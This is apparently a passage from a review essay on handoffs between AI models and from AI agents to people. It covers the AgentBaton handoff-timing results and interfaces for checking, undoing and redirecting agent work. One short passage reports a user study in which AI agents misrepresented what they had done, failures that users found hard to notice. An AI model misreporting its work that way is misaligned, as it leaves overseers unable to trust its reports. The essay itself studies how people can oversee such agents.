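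In *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), strong models began long programming tasks and then passed each one to a weaker model, Qwen 3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on a workstation. The table shows the results on DeepSWE, a set of 113 demanding software tasks, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the senior model. The handoff points are measured as shares of the run that Sol needed to finish the task alone.

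| Who did the work | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 29.2% | $0 |
| Qwen took over after 30% | 56.6% | $1.25 |
| Qwen took over after 60% | 67.3% | $2.77 |
| Qwen took over after 75% | 67.3% | $3.65 |
| Sol alone | 68.1% | $5.32 |

The handoff at 60% had a robustness of 98.8%, though Qwen could solve less than a third of the tasks alone. The researchers counted Qwen's computation as zero, so the real savings are smaller than reported.

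On Terminal-Bench, a more varied set of command-line tasks, the same pair did worse. It solved 69.7% of tasks after a handoff at 30%, the same as Qwen alone, and 77.5% after a handoff at 75%, compared with Sol's 87.6%. In these tests, Qwen could look up Sol's actions in a log file. When the researchers instead gave Qwen the earlier conversation directly, the score for the late handoff rose to 83.2%, but the score for the early one fell to 64.0%.

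Tasks that Qwen failed after one handoff but passed after a slightly later one can help show what makes a handoff succeed. One task was to fit peaks in data from a Raman spectrometer, which analyses how a material scatters light. At the earlier handoff, Sol had inspected the data but hadn't yet worked out the horizontal axis, and Qwen fitted the peaks in the wrong coordinates. By the later handoff, Sol had found and checked the conversion x = 10⁷/x_raw, and Qwen used it to finish the task.

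From such cases they drew three signs that a task is ready:

1. **There is something substantial to work with**, such as a program, a prototype or a required file. A plan or untried code isn't enough.
2. **The work has had real feedback.** An agent has run, tested or inspected it and seen the result. A failed test counts if it exposes a specific problem.
3. **The remaining work is narrow.** It consists of diagnosis, repair, checking or final preparation, and no longer includes choosing the main approach.

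A handover can succeed before the product works. In another task, GLM-5.3 had written a file compressor whose output crashed the decompression program. Qwen failed when it took over at that point, but succeeded when it took over after GLM-5.3 had traced the fault to a particular part of the encoding. The encoder was still broken at the second handover, and Qwen had to rewrite it.

The researchers chose these cases because the outcome changed, and a second attempt at the earlier handoff might have succeeded by luck. A better test is whether the signs predict good handoffs in new tasks. To run this test, they trained AgentBaton, a small model that reads a senior's actions after every turn and decides whether to pass the task on. They trained it on 4,000 runs in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had marked the earliest turn that showed all three signs.

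Across 11 pairs of models and two benchmarks, AgentBaton reduced costs by 66% on average. In 12 of the 22 combinations, accuracy rose or fell by less than 5% of the senior model's score. When Kimi K3 handed over to Qwen, the pair solved 72.6% of the DeepSWE tasks, compared with 73.5% for Kimi alone.

With Sol as the senior, AgentBaton handed over after 27% of the run on average, and the pair solved 60.2% of tasks. Handing over at 60% of the run had raised that to 67.3%. Either the detector triggered too early or the three signs can appear before a junior is ready. GPT-5.6 Luna, a more capable junior, took over at the same points as the first junior and solved 67.3%. AgentBaton times the handoff without accounting for the successor's ability, and a weaker successor may well need a later handoff.

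It is also unclear how much the signs improve on a simple schedule. AgentBaton was 3 to 5 points more accurate than handing over after a fixed number of turns, but about as accurate as handing over after a fixed share of the run. Nobody can use the fixed-share rule in practice, because it requires knowing the length of the run in advance. The margins are also small, given that Li, Jiang and colleagues report two different scores for GLM-5.3 working alone at maximum effort, 61.1% and 69.0%.

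Leaving the decision to the senior didn't work well. When the researchers told the strong models to hand over once they noticed the three signs, Kimi K3 never did, and GLM-5.3 did in only six of 113 tasks. Sol handed over every task, but this cost an average of $3.75, compared with $1.02 under AgentBaton.

### Why the stronger partner should usually start

In the same experiments, having a weak model start the work and a strong one finish it saved little money or lowered accuracy. When Qwen did the first 30% of its usual run and Sol took over, the pair solved 70.8% of the DeepSWE tasks, slightly more than Sol alone, but the cost fell by only 6%. When Kimi K3 took over from Qwen at the 75% point, the pair solved 50.4%, far below the 73.5% that Kimi solved alone.

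*The Handoff Tax* (2026) also found that strong models given a weaker model's full record closed less than half of the quality gap between the two, 47% for a pair of Claude models and 36% for a pair of GPT models. The strong models did better without the record, while weaker models taking over from stronger ones did better with it. A weak model's record may contain too many bad leads to be worth reading, in which case the successor should receive the task and the files but not the full record.

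The opening also mattered when two models worked together throughout. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested 32 language models on small mazes. Each partner saw a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two had to agree on every move. Their score was the share of the shortest route they covered. Almost every model did worse with a copy of itself than alone with both maps, so the difficulty came from working together rather than from solving mazes.

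Many failures came from basic misunderstandings. In one conversation, a copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row and column without stating the order, and its partner read them as column and row. They therefore took (1,2) to be different squares and planned a route on a map that didn't match the real one.

A strong model paired with a weak one generally did no better than one paired with itself, and often did worse, even though it could veto bad moves. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. According to Davidson and colleagues, o3 typically opened by defining the coordinates, stating the starting position and asking for the missing squares. When it spoke second, it tended to imitate its partner's vaguer style.

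In an experiment to isolate the value of a good opening, o3 began the conversation and was then replaced by a second copy of the weak model. A single message from o3 substantially raised the weak pair's score. That message couldn't have given away the route, because o3 had seen only half the map. Bringing o3 in later to help two weak models was less effective, and it helped less the longer they had already talked. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may agree on terms more reliably.

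A handoff note that defines its terms can serve the same purpose as o3's opening message. One extra line explaining the coordinates and colours would make GPT-6 Astra's shorthand game notes much easier to take over.

### Would this work for people?

None of these experiments had a person take over the work. The slugify note would probably help a person too, because it records facts that even an expert programmer can't recover from the files, such as that someone tried a loop and gave up on it. Agreeing on terms at the start would probably also help, since two people who read (1,2) differently will be just as confused.

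The success of full logs is less likely to carry over to people. A log of 87,000 characters is roughly 15,000 words, which would take a person about an hour to read even if it were ordinary prose. A model can take in the whole log at once, but a person would need a short note and a way to look up the details.

Writing each note from the full record should help human readers when an AI writes the notes, because the information is lost before it reaches the reader. This may matter less when people write the notes. Liu modelled the experiment on a 2021 study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, in which chains of people passed on messages about unfamiliar video games and learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. But Liu's games changed their layout between lives and often took several lives to understand, so the difference in results may come from the games rather than from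 who wrote the notes.

The three signs of readiness are the hardest to apply to people. Qwen can program competently, so a narrow repair suits it. But if a person couldn't have written the compressor, having the AI locate a fault in its encoding doesn't make the fault easier to fix. And if the last part of a job is the hardest, waiting until only that part remains would leave the hardest work to the weaker partner.

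Late handoffs also leave the successor with fewer decisions to make. That is fine when the aim is to save money, as it was for AgentBaton. It works poorly for a doctor who is responsible for a treatment plan, because she may know something about the patient that rules out the AI's whole approach. She should see the plan before any of the three signs appear, while it is still easy to change, and she may need a second handoff near the end to check the result.

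People may also trust a note too much. KC and Budathoki told their successors to treat the notes as claims to verify, yet some still accepted a predecessor's mistaken interpretation and did unproductive work based on it. Participants in Recchia's experiments became more confident in an AI's answers even when the answers were wrong, so a warning at the top of a note may not be enough. Marking each statement as tested or untested would at least show readers where to start checking, but nobody has measured whether people would use the labels.

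## Which interfaces and ways of writing help a person take over or check?

A person who takes over an AI's work needs to know its current state, how it got there and what remains to be done. They also need a way to undo or redirect it. Researchers have built displays for each of these needs and tested several on people. Many of their measures are ratings of control, trust or understanding, which can rise even when people get no better at judging the work.

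### A report checked against the log

An agent's own account of its work may not reveal that something has gone wrong. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) identified 23 kinds of failure from 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, such as agents misrepresenting what they had done. They then asked 73 experienced users about these failures, and the users considered the failures they rated most severe to be the hardest to notice. These are users' opinions rather than measurements, but they suggest that people need some evidence besides the agent's word.

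An automatic log can supply some of the information a successor needs. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) had 13 students play a game in which they fetched medicine and carried messages for five patients. After ten minutes, each player wrote a report for an imagined successor. The log recorded movements and deliveries but not conversations, so only the player knew about some of the patients' remaining needs.

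The researchers' system combines the two accounts:

1. A program turns the log into short facts, such as "Lily is in Room 1".
2. A language model extracts facts in the same form from the player's report.
3. The system compares the two sets and marks each fact as confirmed, found in only one source, or disputed.
4. It removes facts that later events have made false. If Lily needed medicine and then received it, the need disappears.
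5. A language model writes the handoff report from the remaining facts.

Bishop and colleagues scored the reports against the true state of the game. They credited each report for the searching it would save a successor and penalized it for false statements. The combined reports saved a median of 549 units of searching, compared with 159 for the players' own reports.

The table gives each kind of generated report a score, which is the amount of searching it failed to save plus three times the penalty for its false statements. Lower scores are better, and the players' own reports had a median score of 1,151.

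| Source of the report | Written by GPT-4.1 mini | Written by GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | 275 | not tested |
| Log and player's report, combined in five steps | 370 | 233 |
| Log and player's report, summarised directly | 773 | 203 |

The five-step procedure reduced the median penalty for false statements from 180 to 46 with the older model. A direct summary did at least as well with the newer model, so the procedure may mainly compensate for a model's weaknesses.

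The combined reports saved more searching, but reports from the log alone had a lower total penalty because players misremembered names and places, and the log often had nothing to show the mistake. This ranking depends on counting each false statement three times, a weight the researchers chose by hand.

Nobody used these reports to resume a game, so the scores only estimate how useful the reports would be. The scoring also ignored advice drawn from experience, such as focusing on one patient at a time. Such advice made up an average of 35% of the clauses in a player's report and could matter a great deal to a newcomer.

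A successor checking the report would benefit most from knowing which statements the log confirmed. The system records this internally, but its finished reports don't show it.

### A diagram of what the agent did

Even an accurate description of the current state doesn't show how the work got there. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Trace2Flow, a program that turns the record of an agent's finished run into a diagram. Each box is a step, such as reading a file or sorting articles, and the lines show which steps use the results of others. Users can open a box to see its input and output, change its settings, and rerun the step.

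Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed runs in which an agent had, for example, screened CVs or sorted news articles. Each participant had only a chat window with the agent's progress list and final output in some sessions, and also had the diagram in others. They judged whether the agent had completed the task correctly and answered questions about how it had done the work. They then did a related task, such as screening the same CVs for a different job.

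| Measure | Chat only | Chat and diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict on the agent's work | 7 of 23 sessions | 15 of 23 sessions |
| Questions about the process answered correctly | 57% | 82% |
| Agent's main steps recalled | 78% | 94% |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 4.47 |
| Related task completed successfully | 13 of 23 sessions | 17 of 23 sessions |

All of these differences except the last were statistically significant. People felt that they understood more, and they did.

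The improvement in verdicts is harder to interpret because every run contained an error. A participant who rejected everything would have scored 100%, so the diagram may have helped partly by making people more suspicious. Suspicion alone wouldn't explain why they also answered more questions about the process correctly.

How much the diagram helped seemed to depend on whether the error changed the diagram's shape. In one task, the agent saved only two of the three required lists of books, so the diagram lacked a branch. All five participants with the diagram gave the right verdict, compared with four of six without it. In another task, the instructions had swapped the destinations of relevant and irrelevant articles. Five of six people with the diagram noticed something was wrong, compared with one of six without it.

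The diagram was less useful when an agent accepted a fictional place on a CV as a location in Europe. Three of six people with the diagram gave the right verdict, compared with two of six without it. The steps were all in order, so people had to question the place name to spot the error. A weaker partner will often have to check work that is well structured but contains a false claim.

People also had to compare the diagram with something else. In the two sessions where participants looked only at the diagram, they gave the wrong verdict. When they had the diagram and compared different sources, such as the instructions and the output, they were right in 11 of 13 sessions. Those who looked only at the final output were right in one of ten sessions. One of them saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the results, and assumed that the agent had succeeded. The people who chose to compare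 sources may have been more careful, so telling everyone to do it might help less than these figures suggest.

The related task is closer to taking over, because participants had to adapt what the agent had done. Those with only the chat wrote a new prompt, while those with the diagram edited it and ran it again. The difference in success could easily be due to chance, and editing the diagram took slightly longer on average (6 minutes 12 seconds) than writing a new prompt (5 minutes 24 seconds). So there is reasonable evidence that the diagram helps people check an agent's work, but little evidence that it helps them continue it.

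Wu and colleagues had also refined Trace2Flow on the tasks they used in the experiment. A language model helps build the diagram, and on new tasks the model could leave out a step or draw a connection that never existed. People who trusted such a diagram might do worse than those who had only the chat.

### Showing a model's reasoning step by step

Changing the format of a written argument can also make it easier to check. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested four formats with 125 people in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. Each person saw ten solutions to school arithmetic problems in one of the formats, and had to say whether each solution was right and, if not, find the wrong step.

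| Format | Errors detected | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 s |
| Text shown one step at a time | 80.6% | about 60 s |
| Lines of simplified program code | 82.5% | about 60 s |
| Graph of how the quantities combine | 85.6% | 57.9 s |

One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The graph would show that 10 tiles make 60 inches, or 5 feet, and 20 tiles make 120 inches, or 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet. If a solution instead multiplied 60 by 120 and divided by 12, it would give 600 square feet. In a graph of that solution, the reader could see that it divided by 12 only once to convert an area.

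These gains are in correct judgments, not just in ratings, and people were also slightly faster. But the three interactive formats also included a problem summary and matching colours for each quantity, so the layout alone may not explain the improvement. The format that kept the text but showed it one step at a time had more than half of the graph's 12-point advantage over plain text, so a developer could get much of the benefit without drawing a graph.

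The researchers drew the solutions from a pool of 450 wrong ones and 50 right ones, so the experiment tested how well people catch errors much more than how well they recognise correct solutions. A format that made people reject more correct solutions could still have done well in this experiment, but it would make extra work for someone checking an AI that is right 95% of the time.

A better format probably saved readers effort rather than giving them an ability they lacked, as in Kirchner's 45-second checks of school arithmetic. A graph of a research proof could show which results depend on a lemma, but an untrained reader still couldn't tell whether the lemma was true.

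A reader can't examine every step of a long reasoning trace, so a new layout may not be enough. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents ReasonDiag, an interface that places the steps along a line, highlights errors and lets readers hide less important steps. It ranks importance partly by how much a step contributes to the final answer. The interface could direct a busy expert to the steps that need checking. But a reader who can't judge a highlighted step would have to trust the highlighting, and would probably pay less attention to any errors it missed.

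### Undoing what the agent has done

When people find an error, they need to know whether they can still reverse it. They can delete an unsent draft, but they can only follow a sent message with a correction, and they may not be able to recover a completed payment.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interface called TaskVM that labels an agent's actions according to these three possibilities. It lets users return to earlier checkpoints and warns them about effects it can't reverse. It also displays what the user wants to change, what must stay the same, and what the applications currently show. If a user postpones a briefing by a day, for example, the calendar entry and the team announcement must change, but a booked flight must not. A separate check of the screen determines whether this has happened, without relying on the agent's report.

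Thirty-seven people, most of them new to agents that operate applications, tried both TaskVM and an ordinary chat interface. The agent's runs were prerecorded, so it made the same mistakes at the same moments in both. Partway through, something changed, such as a simulated colleague editing a record, and the participant had to step in.

| Measure | Chat | TaskVM |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived control over recovery (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 5.56 |
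| Trust in the agent (1 to 7) | 4.36 | 5.54 |
| Questions about the state of the task answered correctly | 44 of 60 (73.3%) | 56 of 66 (84.8%) |
| Average confidence before answering | 70.8% | 70.4% |
| Successful interventions by the end of the task | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 |
| Median time to intervene | 65.7 s | 85.3 s |
| Returns to an earlier state | 4, by 2 people | 17, by 11 people |

The increases in perceived control and trust were statistically significant. The evidence on understanding is much weaker, because only eight people answered questions under both conditions, and their scores showed no reliable difference. TaskVM seemed to slow people down, but the 95% interval for the average difference ran from 9 seconds faster to 49 seconds slower.

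Trust rose by more than a point even though the agent was equally reliable in both conditions. The increase may be reasonable if people were rating the whole system, since TaskVM gave them more ways to recover. But if they were rating the agent's own work, they had no more reason to trust it, and might check it less.

TaskVM and the chat had equal intervention scores, but nobody succeeded with both. By the end of the task, 18 people had succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with the chat, and one with neither. By chance, about nine people should have succeeded with both, and even more if success depended on skill. Each person may have happened to get one easy task and one hard one. Whatever the cause, these scores are poor evidence that the two interfaces are equally good for intervening.

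People used TaskVM's recovery features, and 13 of their 17 returns to an earlier state happened in tasks whose instructions didn't include one. In automated tests with a live model, TaskVM restored the protected information in four of the six cases that required it, so a person who presses an undo button should still check that it worked. Two agents without TaskVM never restored the information in eight cases. Across all 36 test tasks, TaskVM met every requirement in 21, compared with 18 for an agent that worked directly from the screen, but TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long.

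### Redirecting an agent while it works

Returning to an earlier point also lets people try a different instruction. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) tested a tool that lets users edit an earlier message between agents and rerun the work from there. Across eight sessions, participants made 24 edits, 14 of which made a vague plan more specific. In others, they simplified the task to see whether the agents could manage part of it, or changed the plan's goal.

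This lets a person test a guess about what went wrong without doing the rest of the work. But they still have to make a sensible guess, which may be the difficult part for someone who couldn't have planned the task.

People can also redirect an agent by working beside it in the same file. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied professional designers who built web pages with an agent in Figma, a design program. In their first study, ten designers could watch the agent make each change. They quickly saw when it had misunderstood them. But when they edited the page themselves, the agent sometimes undid their work because it couldn't tell their changes from its own. Designers who had this happen stopped intervening.

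The researchers then built Cleo, an agent that tracks the two sets of changes separately. It revises its plan only when the designer's edits conflict with the plan or point in a new direction. Twelve other designers used Cleo for two tasks, in which it carried out 255 requests. The table shows how often the designers took each action at least once while Cleo was working.

| What the designer did | Share of requests |
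|---|---|
| Watched without intervening | 70.2% |
| Left the agent alone and did something else | 69.4% |
| Worked directly on the page or on the agent's output | 33.7% |
| Gave further instructions or a new task | 26.7% |
| Stopped the agent | 7.1% |

In some of this direct work, designers took over from the agent. They completed parts of the page it hadn't reached, or copied its unfinished work and developed the copy themselves. They tended to step in directly when a change, such as one to spacing, was easier to show than to describe. They stopped the agent when they didn't know how to intervene or thought it couldn't do the task.

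Son and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't test whether working alongside the agent, Cleo, produced better pages, so their study shows how designers use such an agent rather than how much it helps. The designers averaged over four years of professional experience and could often do what Cleo was doing. A less capable partner might behave more like the designers who didn't yet know what Cleo could do. Many of those designers watched it from start to finish and held back even when they wanted to intervene.

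### Plans the user can edit

A plan with completed and pending steps shows a person what remains to be done. *Magentic-UI* (2025) argues for making such plans editable before an agent acts, so that the user can add knowledge the agent lacks and notice misunderstandings early. The paper also points out that the plan on the screen doesn't match the agent's internal representation, so the system has to translate the user's edits.

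In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested a spreadsheet agent with 24 people. Before changing anything, the agent asked questions and then presented an editable plan of at most seven sentences. For a household budget, it might ask which period to cover and what income to include. The user could then delete an unwanted category for debt payments and run the first four steps before deciding whether to continue. Each participant also used a version of the agent that started work immediately.

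With the plan, people spent less effort refining the result and rated the tool better for collaboration and creative work, but Kumar and colleagues found no notable differences between the final spreadsheets. Participants mostly seem to have moved the work of explaining what they wanted from the end of the task to the beginning. That can be worthwhile, since mistakes are easier to correct before an agent acts on them.

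The short plans deliberately left out technical details. This makes them readable for people who don't program, but limits what those people can check. A user who approves "calculate monthly spending by category" doesn't know whether the formula will skip the last row.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied people who used agents for everyday tasks and could take part in planning, execution, or both. Taking part in planning improved performance when people fixed a flawed plan, but it could damage a good one. Taking part in execution helped more consistently. Neither made people's trust match the reliability of the plans and results. Approving or editing a plan may therefore make people feel responsible for the work without enabling them to judge it.

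A user can edit an AI's plan by asking for a change in words or by altering the steps directly, and can revise one part or the whole plan. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He and Zhang (2026) found that people mixed these methods, trading off effort, control and risk. For a less capable partner, a small edit may be safest, because rewriting the whole plan could discard good decisions whose purpose they don't understand.

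Someone returning after an absence may also find that the agent has changed the work. In *Omo*, Hapuarachchi and Edwards (2026) propose giving each project a permanent place in a virtual room, hoping that going back there will help the user remember the project. They plan to compare the room with a list of well-named sessions and a fixed two-dimensional layout. They would count a return as successful only if the person could state the original goal, explain what had changed and give an appropriate next instruction, which is a stricter test than asking whether the person feels ready to continue.

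### Asking the model to write for its reader

Clearer writing needs no special interface, and AI developers already ask for some of it in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that because Claude works quickly and with great skill, it may need to take active steps to let people oversee its work. It also encourages Claude to make its choices on long tasks clear and reversible. OpenAI's Model Spec asks models that act on a user's behalf to limit side effects, tell the user about them and favour reversible approaches. Neither document is evidence that readers find the resulting work easier to follow.

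There is good evidence that language models can make other people's writing easier to understand. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) describes a randomised experiment with 4,563 people and 31 texts on subjects including biomedicine, law, finance and aerospace. A model simplified each text while keeping as much of its content as possible. Participants read either the original or the simplified version and answered multiple-choice questions about it.

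Readers of the simplified texts answered 3.9 percentage points more of the questions correctly. The benefit was still about four points when people couldn't look back at the text, which suggests that they had understood or remembered more and weren't just finding the answers faster. The sample was much larger than in any of the interface experiments.

The gain is small, and the task differs from checking or continuing an AI's work because the questions tested whether people understood a text, not whether they could tell if its claims were true. Easier prose might help a reader spot a false step, or it might make a wrong solution more convincing, so an experiment on checking would have to measure accuracy on right and wrong solutions separately.

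The simplification system also had the model refine its own output, so the experiment doesn't show what a single instruction such as "explain this for a beginner" would achieve. West and colleagues prefer to train models with a weaker partner partly because they regard prompts as brittle. Their concern is compatible with the simplification result, because an instruction can help readers on average and still fail on a particular problem. A model might also follow the instruction for a page and then return to its usual shorthand.

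Training a model with a weaker partner means no one has to describe what the reader will find clear, but only people who can retrain the model can use this method. West's version also required both models to divide text into tokens the same way. Any user can write a prompt, so even a modest benefit from prompting could reach far more people.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether telling a model to write its own solutions for a less expert reader helps that reader check or continue them. The instruction could change the model's method as well as its wording. For example, the model might prove the formula for 1 + 2 + … + n by induction rather than with generating functions if the reader knows only school algebra. On a harder problem, there might be no method the reader could follow, or the model might fail to find one.
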